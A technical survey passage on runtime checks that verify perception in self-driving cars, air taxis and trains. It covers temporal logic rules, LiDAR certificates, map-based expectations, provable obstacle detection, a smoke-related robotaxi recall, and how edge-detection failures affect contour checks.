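The fourth column shows that only frame 0 meets the condition before the first arrow, so the implication is automatically true for the other five frames. For frame 0, the implication requires a "yes" in the last column for frames 0 to 5. Frame 1 fails this requirement because the object is still a cyclist but the confidence has dropped to 0.57, so the formula is false for this trace.

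A checker can report this violation after one frame, but it needs all five to establish that a cyclist passed. At ten frames per second, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in five frames.

Fainekos and colleagues found a similar violation in a KITTI recording, where the cyclist was missing from frames 84 and 85. They suggest a relaxed rule that also accepts a pedestrian within 40 pixels of where the cyclist was. If distances are measured between box centres, frames 2, 3 and 4 of the six above no longer violate the rule, but frame 1 still does because of its low confidence. The relaxed rule avoids alarms when the detector recognises a rider but not the bicycle, but it also allows the kind of label switching that caused problems for the Uber vehicle.

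A violation doesn't show which class was right, either. If the checker rejected both the cyclist and the pedestrian detections, the car would lose track of a real person. It makes more sense to keep the object and discard only its class, so that the planner allows for the movements of both a cyclist and a pedestrian.

The result also depends on the numbers that identify the objects. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned them by hand and acknowledge that some are wrong, which can be seen by comparing boxes between frames. The boxes of object 2 in frames 1 and 2 have an IoU of 0.76, so the change from cyclist to pedestrian looks real. But the pedestrian numbered as object 2 in frame 4 has an IoU of only 0.43 with object 2 in frame 3, and 0.82 with object 3 in that frame. It is a different detection with the wrong number, so the formula registers a class switch that the detector didn't make.

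### Evaluating formulas while the car drives

The program PerceMon evaluates such formulas during operation. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) connected it to the driving simulator CARLA, where it receives each new frame's detections from a YOLO detector and a tracker. It calculates how many past and future frames a formula needs and keeps only that many in memory. The cyclist rule needs the next five frames, so the complete result for a frame arrives five frames late. A rule that an object must keep its class until it disappears can span any number of frames, so it doesn't fit into a memory of fixed size.

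The researchers tested two formulas that compare each frame with the previous one, so the verdict is available immediately. One requires that every object with confidence above 0.8 was also present in the previous frame with confidence above 0.7, unless the object is near the edge of the image. This exception prevents alarms about objects that have just entered the view.

This formula is meant to expose detectors that lose objects for a frame, but it starts from the objects in the current frame. If a pedestrian is detected, missed and detected again, the alarm therefore comes in the third frame, not in the second, when the detector misses them. To raise it earlier, the rule would have to start from the objects in the previous frame and require each to be present now. The published rule also raises a false alarm when a person steps out from behind a parked car and the detector correctly recognises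 them at once.

The other formula is supposed to catch jumps. Each object's box must share more than 30% of its area with the box of the same object in the previous frame. With $B(id)$ for the box, the published version is

$$\forall id_1.\ \text{previous}\Big(\exists id_2.\big(id_1=id_2 \Rightarrow \tfrac{\text{Area}(B(id_1)\,\cap\,B(id_2))}{\text{Area}(B(id_1))}\ge 0.3\big)\Big)$$

where $id_1$ ranges over the current frame and $id_2$ over the previous one. This is almost always true. The formula needs only one object $id_2$ that satisfies the implication, and any object with a different number satisfies it automatically, because $id_1 = id_2$ is then false. In the KITTI trace, object 3 moves 355 pixels to the right between frames 0 and 1 because of a numbering error, and its two boxes share no area. The formula still accepts it, since frame 0 also contains a car with another number. Replacing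 "there is an $id_2$" with "for every $id_2$" would fix the rule.

Balakrishnan and colleagues measured only how long the evaluation took, so the slip doesn't affect their results:

| Average number of objects | Lost-object rule | Jump rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

The time to check a formula grows exponentially with its number of object variables. With ten objects, two variables give 100 combinations to test and four give 10,000. The measured time rises much more steeply from five to ten objects than the number of pairs would explain, and the paper doesn't explain why. Even so, 0.63 milliseconds is less than 1% of the time between frames at ten frames per second. Checking a formula that compares a few objects takes far less time than the tracking it relies on. But the experiments don't show how many detector errors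 the rules would catch or how many false alarms they would raise.

### Overlap and occlusion

Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), the notation of Hekmatnejad and colleagues, treats each box as a set of points, so a formula can combine boxes as well as compare their attributes. In STPL, $\sigma(id)$ is the box of an object, $\sqcap$ gives the part that two boxes share, and a boxed $\exists$ tests whether a region contains any points. For example, the boxes of two objects overlap if $\boxed{\exists}\,(\sigma(id_1)\sqcap\sigma(id_2))$ is true.

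The operators "always" and "eventually" also have spatial versions, marked with an $s$, which produce a region instead of a truth value. Spatial "always" is the area that a box covers in every frame of a period, and spatial "eventually" is the area that it covers in at least one. This formula requires each box to keep some area in common over four frames:

$$\Box\,\forall id.\ \boxed{\exists}\;\Box^{s}_{[0,3]}\,\sigma(id)$$

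In the KITTI trace, car 1 passes for frames 0 to 3 because its four boxes share an area of 155 by 114 pixels. Object 3 fails because of its jump.

The period has to suit the frame rate. A pedestrian half a metre wide, 20 metres from the camera in the earlier example, has a box 25 pixels wide. If the pedestrian runs across the road at 3 metres per second, the box moves 15 pixels in a tenth of a second. At ten frames per second, it moves 45 pixels over four frames and no longer overlaps its first position, so the rule would reject a correct detection. At 25 frames per second, the box moves only 18 pixels over the same four frames and passes.

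Spatial operators can also distinguish a missed object from a hidden one. If the detector reports an object with high confidence, far from the edges of the image, and the object is gone in the next frame, one STPL rule requires its box to overlap the box of another object that could have hidden it. A lost-object alarm that uses this rule would not go off when a cyclist disappears behind a van.

However, overlap in the image doesn't show which object is in front. If a pedestrian walks between the camera and a parked car, their boxes overlap even though the car isn't hiding the pedestrian. If the detector then misses the pedestrian, the rule treats the missed detection as occlusion by the car and raises no alert. Comparing the distances implied by the bottom edges of the boxes would help, because only a nearer object can hide another.

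Hekmatnejad and colleagues ran the occlusion rule on KITTI's human-drawn labels and found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of 21 recordings. One recording of 390 images contained three cars with such labels, which the program found in less than two seconds. This is evidence that the rule works as a filter for large datasets, but it doesn't measure how the rule performs on a detector's errors.

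Their program analyses finished recordings, not live video. Evaluating arbitrary STPL formulas is PSPACE-hard, so no known method can do it in polynomial time in the worst case. The researchers identify a restricted class of formulas that can be evaluated in polynomial time. In this class, no part of a formula that stores a new frame number may refer to a frame or object stored earlier. The cyclist rule as written breaks this restriction because the part that stores $y$ also uses $x$. An equivalent version without $y$, which counts the frames since $x$, belongs to the faster class.

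STPL can also work without object numbers. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest treating two detections as the same object if their boxes overlap and their classes match. This is enough for rules about size or confidence, but it can't detect a class switch, because detections with different classes don't count as the same object.

### Why a steady mistake passes

Size limits compare a box with the camera's geometry or with labelled examples. Temporal rules mostly compare the detector with itself, so the two kinds of check miss different errors:

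| Error | Size limits | Rules over several frames |
|---|---|---|
| Steady ghost of an impossible size | catch it | miss it |
| Object that flickers | miss it | catch it |
| Switch to a class of similar size | miss it | catch it |
| Jump to a place where the size still fits | miss it | catch it |
| Steady wrong class of similar size | miss it | miss it |
| Object never detected | nothing to test | nothing to test |

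If the detector reports a pedestrian as a cyclist in every frame with a confidence of 0.9, it satisfies the cyclist rule. It also passes the size check, because the pedestrian is about as tall as a cyclist. A detector that returns no objects satisfies every rule that begins "for every object", because there are no objects to check.

Agreement over several frames is weaker evidence than the same number of independent checks, because consecutive frames show almost the same picture. If an unusual coat or a low sun misleads the network in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. For a detector that gives the wrong class in 10% of frames, five wrong answers in a row would happen about once in 100,000 times if the errors were independent, but the actual chance may be close to 10%. Requiring agreement over a longer period mainly filters out brief disturbances. The same dependence between frames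 affects monitors that apply temporal formulas to learned image features instead of boxes.

A measurement that doesn't come from the detector can expose some mistakes that persist from frame to frame. Suppose a poster shows a person 1.2 metres tall, with the feet half a metre above the road. For a camera at 1.5 metres, the implied height is 1.5 × 1.2 / 1.0 = 1.8 metres, so the figure passes the size check in every frame. But the implied distance is always 1.5 times the real one, so when the car drives 10 metres towards the poster, the figure seems to come 15 metres closer. If the car is travelling at 50 km/h, a real person would have to run towards it at 25 km/h to produce the same effect. A checker that knows the car's speed could therefore reject the detection. If the poster stood on the ground and showed the person at full size, it would pass this check too.

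## Checks on LiDAR points and on objects the network missed

Checks on contours, templates and box sizes all test a statement of the same form. With $D$ for the set of detections and $\varphi$ for the property, it is

$$\forall d \in D:\ \varphi(d)$$

If the detector returns nothing, $D$ is empty and the statement is true, as with the rules over several frames. A locomotive whose detector overlooks a stop sign therefore gets no alarm from the contour check, which Roßbach and Leuschel built only to prevent false positives. A check for missed objects has to start from the scene instead. With $W$ for the objects that are really there, it would be

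$$\forall o \in W\ \exists d \in D:\ d \text{ matches } o$$

A checker has no access to $W$ while the car drives, so it has to use a set $E$ of objects expected from some other source. Earlier frames are one source, but only for objects that the detector has already found once. Other possible sources are raw LiDAR points, a map, a simpler second detector and the sensors of other vehicles. The checker can't catch a missed object that isn't in $E$, and it raises a false alarm if $E$ includes something that isn't there.

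### A certificate made of laser points

A LiDAR sends out laser beams in many directions, and each sweep produces a cloud of points whose positions are accurate to within a few centimetres.

In the certificate that Guajardo and colleagues designed, the controller sorts these points into sets, one for each object. It adds a velocity for each set, a label that separates the road and other ground from everything else, and a "traversal", which is a list of pairs of points that links the set together. The checker then applies five tests:

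| Test | Condition | Error it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial contiguity | The points in each pair are no more than a fixed distance apart | Several objects merged into one |
| Consistent velocity | The points in each pair move at the set's velocity, within a tolerance | Several objects merged into one |
| Sufficient density | Every cell of a grid over the space ahead contains at least one point | An object left out |
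| Ground height | Every point labelled as ground is at ground level | An obstacle labelled as road |
| Collision distance | No point of a set is within the stopping distance | Driving too fast towards an obstacle |

The contiguity test works only if the pairs connect every point in the set. The checker should also test that they do, a check the paper doesn't mention, because otherwise a traversal that skipped the gap between a pedestrian and a car would pass.

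Guajardo and colleagues calculate the stopping distance from both velocities and assumed maximum decelerations, but print no formula. If the car brakes from speed $v_c$ at $a_c$, and the object ahead brakes from $v_o$ at $a_o$, a simple version is

$$d = \frac{v_c^2}{2a_c} - \frac{v_o^2}{2a_o}$$

Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), and both it and the car ahead can brake at 7 m/s². If the car ahead is stationary, it must be at least 13.8 metres away. If it is moving ahead at 10 m/s, it can be as close as 6.6 metres. Each half-second of delay before braking adds 6.9 metres to these distances.

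Merging objects is dangerous because the collision test can then accept too short a distance. With the same numbers as before, a cyclist crossing the road has no speed in the car's direction, so the required distance is 13.8 metres. If the controller merges the cyclist with the moving car and gives both a velocity of 10 m/s, the test requires only 6.6 metres and accepts a cyclist 10 metres away. The velocity test catches this error because the cyclist's points don't move at the velocity of the set.

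However, it needs a three-dimensional velocity for every point. Most LiDAR units don't measure velocity, and the others measure only the component along the beam. A simulator can supply the rest, but the paper doesn't explain how a real car would get it.

Taken literally, the collision test also covers the road, whose nearest points are always within the stopping distance. The program presumably skips sets labelled as ground. The collision test would then miss an obstacle labelled as ground, which is why the ground-height test matters. That test needs a good estimate of ground level, since a road that rises by 3% is 1.2 metres higher 40 metres ahead.

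### Why the certificate needs readings everywhere

Guajardo and colleagues count only the presence of readings as evidence that the road is clear. A signed reading from the road surface 30 metres ahead shows that the beam travelled 30 metres without hitting anything. If the absence of obstacle points also counted as evidence, a bug that deleted a pedestrian's points would produce the same certificate as an empty road.

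The density test applies this rule to the whole scene. If the controller leaves out a pedestrian's points, the cells the pedestrian fills contain no points and the test fails. The test checks every cell rather than every detection, so it checks just as many cells when the detector finds nothing.

The size of the cells limits what the test can catch, because the controller needs to supply only one point per cell. If a cell contains the edge of a pedestrian and some road, the controller can pass the test for that cell with a point on the road. An object is certain to fill a whole cell only if it is at least two cells wide and two cells high. With cells of half a degree, two cells span 0.7 metres at a distance of 40 metres, which is wider than many pedestrians.

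The sky reflects nothing, so the certificate has to represent it with points at infinite distance. This weakens the rule, because a very absorbent surface can also return no light. The sensor's signature on such a point proves only that the sensor received no reflection, so the way may still be blocked. A stricter checker could accept infinite distances only where no surface should be within range. For example, a beam angled 5 degrees below the horizontal from a sensor 2 metres above a flat road should hit the road after 23 metres, so a missing reflection there would be a reason to slow down.

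Guajardo and colleagues ran four scenarios in the CARLA simulator. In the first two, the car follows another car and approaches a stationary one. In the third, modelled on the Uber crash, a bicycle crosses the road. In the last, two vehicles ahead are so close together that the controller doesn't distinguish them. The paper gives no error rates and describes the outcome only for the bicycle scenario. The controller had separated the objects correctly, and the checker found the bicycle too close for the car's speed. This example demonstrates the collision test, but it doesn't show the checker detecting a perception error.

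One of the three limitations acknowledged in the paper is that the checks can't detect when the controller has split one object into several, because they test coherence only within each set. For braking, this seems less serious than merging several objects into one, since every part still has to pass the velocity and collision tests.

Surfaces that the laser hits at a shallow angle can also cause false alarms. At 30 metres, two beams 0.2 degrees apart are about 10 centimetres apart, but they land about 1.2 metres apart on a wall at 5 degrees to the beams. A checker that allows at most half a metre between points would report a gap in the wall. Guajardo and colleagues attribute this failure to the density test, although a limit on the distance between points belongs to the contiguity test. They consider the failure a basic limit of LiDAR, because the readings can't show whether the surface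 continues between two points.

The tests also don't account for sensor noise or individual points the sensor fails to record, so a single missing point could leave a cell empty and stop the car.

### A map that says where a sign must stand

For a fixed object such as a railway sign, a map can provide the expectation. If $M$ contains the mapped signs that should be in view, the checker tests

$$\forall m \in M\ \exists d \in D:\ |\text{position}(d) - \text{position}(m)| \le \delta$$

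An empty list of detections now violates the condition whenever a sign should be visible.

The checker must know where the train is to convert the sign's position on the map into a position in the image. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the sign is 3 metres to the right of its line of sight, then from 30 metres away the sign should appear 1,000 × 3 / 30 = 100 pixels to the right of the image centre. If the train's estimated position along the track is wrong by 5 metres, the real offset is 86 or 120 pixels, depending on the direction of the error. From 10 metres away, the expected offset is 300 pixels, and the same error makes the real offset 200 or 600. A fixed tolerance in pixels therefore works much better when the sign is farther away.

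Gruteser and colleagues also used the map to handle false detections in their simulated shunting yard. The detector's false reports still reached the controller, which ignored any signal reported where the map showed none. On a real railway, the same rule would make the controller ignore a temporary stop sign that nobody had added to the map.

The check in that simulation required each signal to be detected only once, so trains could still run past a signal that later changed to stop. Requiring a current reading in every frame until the signal leaves the view would fix this, but a single missed frame would then stop the train. Allowing a few missed frames would be a reasonable compromise at shunting speed.

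### An obstacle detector with proven limits

Maps don't contain pedestrians or parked lorries. Depth Clustering, an older LiDAR algorithm, can detect them without a neural network, and *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves which obstacles it will always find. The paper first reduces the task to finding how far away an obstacle is and which stretch of road it blocks, because a car can avoid a collision without knowing what kind of object is in the way.

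The algorithm examines one vertical column of laser points at a time, starting with the lowest, which it assumes to be on the road. For each point $r$, it calculates the slope of the line from the point below, using the height difference $\Delta z$ and the horizontal difference $\Delta x$:

$$\alpha_r = \operatorname{atan2}(|\Delta z|, |\Delta x|) \qquad \text{obstacle if } |\alpha_r - \alpha_{r-1}| > \alpha_{th}$$

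The slope is 0 degrees on a flat road and 90 degrees on the back of a lorry. The researchers set the threshold $\alpha_{th}$ to 10 degrees.

Their main theorem is that the algorithm always detects an upright obstacle on flat ground if at least two beams hit it. The slope goes from 0 degrees on the road to some value $\alpha$ at the first point on the obstacle, then to 90 degrees at the second. The two jumps are $\alpha$ and $90 - \alpha$ degrees, so at least one must be 45 degrees or more, far above the threshold.

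For example, a sensor is 2.18 metres above the road, its beams are 0.32 degrees apart, and a box is 30 metres away. If the last beam in front of the box meets the road at 29 metres, the next two reach the box's position at heights of 9 and 26 centimetres. Both beams hit a box 40 centimetres high. The slopes between successive points are then 0, 5 and 90 degrees, and the algorithm detects the box from the jump between 5 and 90. Only the lower beam hits a box 20 centimetres high, so the slope rises by just 5 degrees and the algorithm treats the box as road.

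The researchers extended the theorem to cover sloping obstacles, obstacles with a gap beneath them, hills and small measurement errors. For the roof sensor used in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of recorded drives, they calculated that the minimum detectable height stays below half a metre at every distance up to 75 metres.

The guarantee depends on three conditions. Every beam that hits something solid within range must return to the sensor, so the guarantee doesn't hold in smoke, fog, dust or rain, or for surfaces that are extremely absorbent, reflective or transparent. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 18 centimetres at 75 metres. At least one beam must also reach the road in front of the obstacle, so the roof sensor can't cover the nearest 6.7 metres without lower sensors.

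To test the algorithm, the researchers chose 16 scenes at random from the clear-weather recordings in the dataset:

| Step | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Labelled in the 16 scenes | 98,224 |
| Not too close for the roof sensor | 93,030 |
| On a possible collision course | 7,565 |
| Detected, according to the automatic comparison | 7,402 |
| Apparent misses blamed on labels that were too large or misplaced | 153 |
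| Apparent misses where the algorithm had split a vehicle in two | 10 |
| Misses left after inspection | 0 |

The zero miss rate depends on 163 decisions the researchers made by hand after seeing the failures. Their explanations are plausible, and they publish examples, but the automatic comparison alone gives 2.2%. The obstacles also aren't independent cases. All ten splits involved the same vehicle in consecutive frames.

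The test doesn't measure how often the algorithm reports an obstacle that isn't there. The full program has further steps to suppress these false reports by filtering noise and grouping points. Those steps might also remove a real obstacle, so the theorem covers only the separation of obstacles from the road.

### From detection range to a speed limit

A known detection range makes it possible to calculate a safe speed. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) builds a complete system on this basis. A "mission layer" with neural networks drives the car, and a "safety layer" runs Depth Clustering alongside it. The car brakes if the safety layer finds an obstacle that the detector's output doesn't cover and that the car could hit. The obstacles the safety layer finds form the set $E$.

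The researchers chose to focus on missed obstacles after looking at four fatal crashes with published investigation reports. The car's software had failed to detect a truck in one crash, a white semi-trailer in another and a crash barrier's cushion in a third. The fourth was the Uber crash.

If the safety layer needs a time $L$ to react and the car brakes at $a$, it covers a distance $D = vL + v^2/2a$ before it stops. Solving for the speed gives the limit

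$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

The researchers calculate a speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, using $a = 7.5$ m/s², $L = 0.01$ seconds and the 0.75-metre-high back of a saloon car as the obstacle. This speed implies that $D$ is only about 21 metres, although the simulated LiDAR had a range of 100 metres. Beyond 21 metres or so, the beams are too far apart to guarantee that enough of them will hit a low obstacle.

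The reaction time is optimistic, since the paper's measurements show worst cases of 0.038 seconds for the obstacle detection and 0.010 seconds for the comparison. But using the total of 0.048 seconds lowers the limit only to about 17.4 m/s. Distance errors matter more. The Waymo test counted an obstacle as detected even if its distance was overestimated by up to 10 centimetres plus 5%, which is 2.1 metres for an obstacle 40 metres away, while the simulation allowed a safety margin of only 0.1 metres.

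The researchers simulated a car approaching a stationary car 10 to 100 metres ahead, at starting speeds between 5 and 40 m/s. They tested three versions, for a total of 2,400 runs. In the first, the mission layer drove alone. In the second, the car braked immediately, which gives the best possible result. In the third, they deleted the obstacle from the detector's output and relied on the safety layer to respond to it. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the third version did as well as immediate braking. Some runs still ended in a collision, because a car at 15 m/s needs 15 metres to stop and can't avoid an obstacle 10 metres away. Above 17.71 m/s, the third version had more collisions than immediate braking.

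This agrees with the theorem, but the test was narrow. Only three of the eight speeds were below the limit, and every run used the same kind of obstacle. The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road inside the stopping distance. The safety layer also reported some obstacles that weren't there, and the car braked slightly more often than with the mission layer alone.

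The safety layer reacts only to objects the detector misses. In an example from the paper, a deer jumps in front of the car. The safety layer brakes while the detector misses the deer, but stops braking as soon as the detector reports it, even if the car then hits the deer. Swerving or braking hard might cause a worse crash, and the safety layer cannot judge that, so it leaves the rest of the decision to the unverified software.

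*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to air taxis with a LiDAR underneath the aircraft. It adds a simple test that compares the measured distance with the expected one. If the aircraft is 40 metres above the landing pad and the beam pointing straight down measures 38.2 metres, something 1.8 metres high is standing on the pad.

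They also replaced the fixed assumption about braking with the controller's running estimate of the available deceleration. With wind, a full load and two failed engines, the aircraft can count on only 1.34 m/s², but the estimate is usually much higher. Using it made a simulated landing from 100 metres take 34.2% less time, and none of the simulated landings ended in a collision. However, a sudden gust can lower the limit when the aircraft is already descending too fast to meet it. The simulation also didn't test the comparison between the program's detections and a neural network's, because it contained no neural detector and the program treated every obstacle it found as one that the network had missed.

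### Observations from other vehicles and the roadside

A car's LiDAR can't detect objects around a corner or behind a van. In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose that nearby connected vehicles and roadside sensors broadcast lists of detected objects in a standard format. Pedestrians' phones could add their own positions. A monitor would combine these reports into a common model of the scene and compare each car's detections with it. If several participants report a cyclist and one car doesn't, the monitor could hand control of that car to a fallback system.

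The researchers propose a concept but report no results. They describe a simulation in which they would delete objects from a car's messages to test whether the monitor detects the deletions, but they don't report having run it.

Delay is the main practical problem. The participants don't measure at the same moment, and their messages take different times to arrive. A car at 50 km/h moves 4.2 metres in 0.3 seconds, so an old and a new report of the same car can look like two vehicles, one of which a participant missed. The monitor can predict where each object has moved, but this adds errors. It can also reject late messages, but these might include the only report of a pedestrian. Running the monitor on a roadside computer would keep it independent of the car's own faults but add delay.

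The comparison must also allow for what each car can see. A car whose detector works perfectly will still miss a pedestrian hidden behind a van. Warning the driver or planner about the pedestrian is still useful, but counting the missed detection as a perception fault would trigger the fallback at every busy junction. If all the participants use similar networks, they may also all miss the same unusual object.

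### Smoke

Bad air undermines the LiDAR checks in particular. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much of the sensor's range $R$ remains, based on how strongly the air weakens the beam:

$$R_{\text{now}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{clear}}}{\sigma_{\text{now}}}\,R_{\text{clear}}$$

The researchers give typical $\sigma$ values of 0.1 in clear air, 1 in haze and 10 in fog, which means that a range of 100 metres in clear air shrinks to 10 metres in haze and 1 metre in fog. A 10-metre range would lower the simulated car's speed limit from 64 to about 44 km/h. At 1 metre, the beams from a sensor 2.3 metres above the road wouldn't reach the ground, and the guarantee no longer applies at any speed. The software also has to detect that its range has shrunk, which the researchers leave to other work. Particles can also reflect the beam, which produces points where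 there is no solid object.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Amazon's subsidiary Zoox filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, gives an example of this kind of omission. On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi came to a fire where heavy smoke hid the emergency scene and no cones closed the road. It drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under guidance from a remote operator. The report describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations.

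The recall covered all 105 vehicles running the software. Zoox found no injuries and no other such event, and released an update on July 15. According to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026), the top US road-safety official had complained the week before of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews.

The recall report leaves the cause field blank and doesn't describe what the individual sensors measured, so it is impossible to tell which check would have helped. A rule about detected objects would have had nothing to test if the software reported no smoke. A permanent map can't contain a fire, although Zoox's temporary measure of keeping its cars away from active fire scenes similarly used outside information about what the cars would encounter. Checking for the road surface is a more general approach. If smoke blocks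 the beams that should reach the road ahead, a checker can detect that those readings are absent or too short and slow the car down without recognising smoke.

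## When feature extraction fails

Every check described so far has two steps. A program $F$ turns the sensor data $I$ into features, such as contours, box sizes or groups of laser points, and a property $\varphi$ is then true or false of those features:

$$V(I) = \varphi(F(I))$$

The verdict $V$ therefore concerns the features, and it applies to the object only if the features match the object. When blur hides the black bar of a stop sign, a border-following program finds one white disc instead of two halves. The program traces the blurred image correctly, but its result does not match the sign.

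Roßbach and Leuschel assume that the contour algorithm is correctly implemented when they state what a proof of their checker would have to show. Even a correct implementation would merge the two halves in a blurred image. They also write that a correct checker removes all false positives. This would be true only if the features matched the sign in every image and nothing else could have those features.

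### How a sign loses its contours

This table lists how common disturbances affect Sh0, the stop sign with a horizontal black bar across a white disc:

| Disturbance | Effect on the contours | Likely verdict on a correct detection |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | The bar fades and the halves merge | reject |
| Low light | The white halves fall below the brightness threshold | reject |
| Occlusion | A post or branch hides part of a half, or splits it | usually reject |
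| Perspective or a tilted camera | The bar appears at another angle | reject beyond 18 degrees |
| Dirt | Dirt on the sign breaks a contour, and dirt on the lens may add one | either |
| Badly placed box | The crop cuts off part of a half | reject if the cut is large |
| Unsuitable threshold | The halves merge with a bright background or break into patches | usually reject |

Small signs are especially sensitive to blur. If a distant sign is 10 pixels wide, its bar is about 2 pixels thick. Suppose blur replaces every pixel with the average of a 5 by 5 window. In the middle of the bar, each window contains three white rows and two black ones, so the blurred bar has 60% of the brightness of white. A threshold of 50% turns it white, which joins the two halves into a single disc. That disc covers 79% of a tight crop, above the checker's upper limit of 30%, so the checker discards it and rejects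 the sign.

A badly placed box can have the same result in a sharp image. If the box is too low by 13% of its height, it cuts off enough of the upper half to make the two areas differ by more than 20%. Its IoU with the correct box is still 0.77.

### What noise does to edges

No one has directly measured how the railway checker's contour search performs under such disturbances, but several studies of edge detection show what to expect. Edge detectors locate sharp changes in brightness, and contours run along these changes.

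Sadiq, Ochia and colleagues (2024), in *On the Accuracy of Edge Detectors in Number Plate Extraction*, added noise to photographs of clean, dirty and faded number plates. They scored the results with Pratt's figure of merit, where $k_I$ is the number of real edge pixels, $k_A$ the number of detected ones and $l_i$ the distance from a detected pixel to the real edge:

$$h = \frac{1}{\max(k_I, k_A)}\sum_{i=1}^{k_A}\frac{1}{1+\tfrac{1}{9}\,l_i^2}$$

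A perfect result scores 1, and a pixel that is 3 pixels away from the real edge counts half. These are some of the scores:

| Edge detector | No noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Canny | 0.857 | 0.461 |
| Laplacian | 0.691 | 0.281 |
| Roberts | 0.418 | 0.240 |
| Sobel | 0.410 | 0.401 |
| The researchers' earlier method, with a noise filter | 0.855 | 0.855 |

At 50% noise, none of the methods gave a meaningful result. The study is small, and its text describes a different kind of noise from the one its code adds. The numbers are therefore only a rough guide, but they suggest that a filter designed for the expected noise can make a large difference.

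The score $h$ doesn't show how an edge detector fails. If there are 100 real edge pixels and the detector finds 50 of them and nothing else, $h$ is 0.5. If it finds all 100 and adds another 100 far from any real edge, $h$ is also about 0.5. These failures are very different for a checker, because the first removes contours and the second adds them.

In practice, edge detectors both miss real detail and report false edges. *Smoothness-based Edge Detection using Low-SNR Camera for Robot Navigation* (2017) tested classical detectors on two noisy thermal images and found many short false edges and dots. The type of error also depends on the detector. In *Beyond Paired Data* (2025), which matches drone images to maps, a line detector called LSD removed too much detail, while two neural edge detectors often produced dense edges with spurious detail. In *Contour-guided Image Completion with Perceptual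 Grouping* (2021), both classical and more recent edge detectors failed on faint letters under heavy noise.

There is a mathematical reason why no setting avoids both failures. Ofir, Galun and colleagues (2017), in *On Detection of Faint Edges in Noisy Images*, treat edge detection as a search through $K$ candidate lines of length $L$. For each candidate, the program takes the average brightness in a strip on either side and halves the difference. It keeps the line if the result exceeds

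$$T = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(K/\delta)}{wL}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $w$ is the combined width of the two strips, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that an image of pure noise produces an edge.

With $\sigma = 20$ on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, $w = 4$, $K = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.5$, a line 100 pixels long needs a difference of about 9 brightness levels between its sides to be detected, and a line 25 pixels long needs about 18. A lower threshold would allow fainter edges to be detected but also produce more false ones. The formula assumes that the noise in each pixel is independent, so enlarging a small sign to 206 by 206 pixels doesn't make fainter edges detectable, because the added pixels aren't independent measurements.

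Smoothing the image beforehand reduces noise, but Ofir and colleagues point out that it also weakens edges and can blend neighbouring ones. It can therefore blend the two edges of a thin black bar.

Disturbances that only change an image's brightness seem to do less harm than those that affect its structure. *COD10K-C* (2026) tested neural networks that outline camouflaged objects. In simulated fog, they kept about 97% of their original score. Noise lowered one network's score by 23%, and motion blur lowered another's by 25%. A classical contour program with a fixed brightness threshold could do much worse in fog than these networks did.

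### Lost contours and extra contours

Whether a lost feature leads to rejection or acceptance depends on the form of the property. The contour check accepts a detection if there is a pair of contours that meets its conditions. If $C$ is a set of contours and $C'$ contains the same contours and some more, then

$$\exists\,(c_1,c_2)\in C:\ \varphi(c_1,c_2)\ \Rightarrow\ \exists\,(c_1,c_2)\in C':\ \varphi(c_1,c_2)$$

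Extra contours can therefore only turn a rejection into an acceptance, and lost contours can only do the opposite. A property about all points behaves the other way round, because every additional point is another chance to violate it:

| Property | Example | If features are lost | If false features appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a pair such that ... | Contour check | Correct detections may fail | Wrong detections may pass |
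| All points satisfy ... | No laser point within the stopping distance | An obstacle may go unnoticed | Snow may stop the car |
| Every cell contains a point | Density test for LiDAR | A clear road may fail | A false point may hide a gap |

The LiDAR certificate of Guajardo and colleagues combines the last two forms, so its density test can catch lost points that its distance test would miss. The contour check has no such second test, so its safety depends on clutter rarely forming a suitable pair.

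A crop with $n$ contours has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 5 contours give 10 pairs and 20 give 190. The expected number of chance matches is the number of tests times the probability that a single test succeeds by chance. *A Contrario Selection of Optimal Partitions for Image Segmentation* (2013) calls this expected number the number of false alarms. If one random pair in 1,000 satisfies the property, a crop with 5 contours produces 0.01 false matches on average and a crop with 20 produces 0.19.

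The railway checker's size filter considerably reduces the number of pairs. No more than ten separate regions can each cover at least 10% of a crop, so at most 45 pairs remain, unless some contours lie inside others.

A checker could also become stricter as the clutter increases. To keep the expected number of false matches at 0.01 with 190 pairs, each pair may match by chance only about once in 19,000 times. *Image Anomalies* (2018), a review of detection methods, compares this rule to the Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter as the number of tests grows.

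Such a rule also makes real patterns harder to confirm. *Psychophysics, Gestalts and Games* (2018) describes a program that applies one to dots in a picture. The program finds a row of aligned dots but no longer reports it when the researchers add random dots around it, even though the row is unchanged. A sign in front of a cluttered background would be harder to confirm for the same reason, so the rule replaces some false acceptances with false rejections.

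Besides clutter, extra contours can also appear when a real contour breaks into pieces that match. For example, suppose a stop sign's disc fills the crop and its bar is a fifth as wide as the disc. A pole's dark shadow, a tenth as wide as the disc, runs vertically through the middle and splits the two white halves into four quarters. Each quarter covers about 13% of the crop, which is within the size limits.

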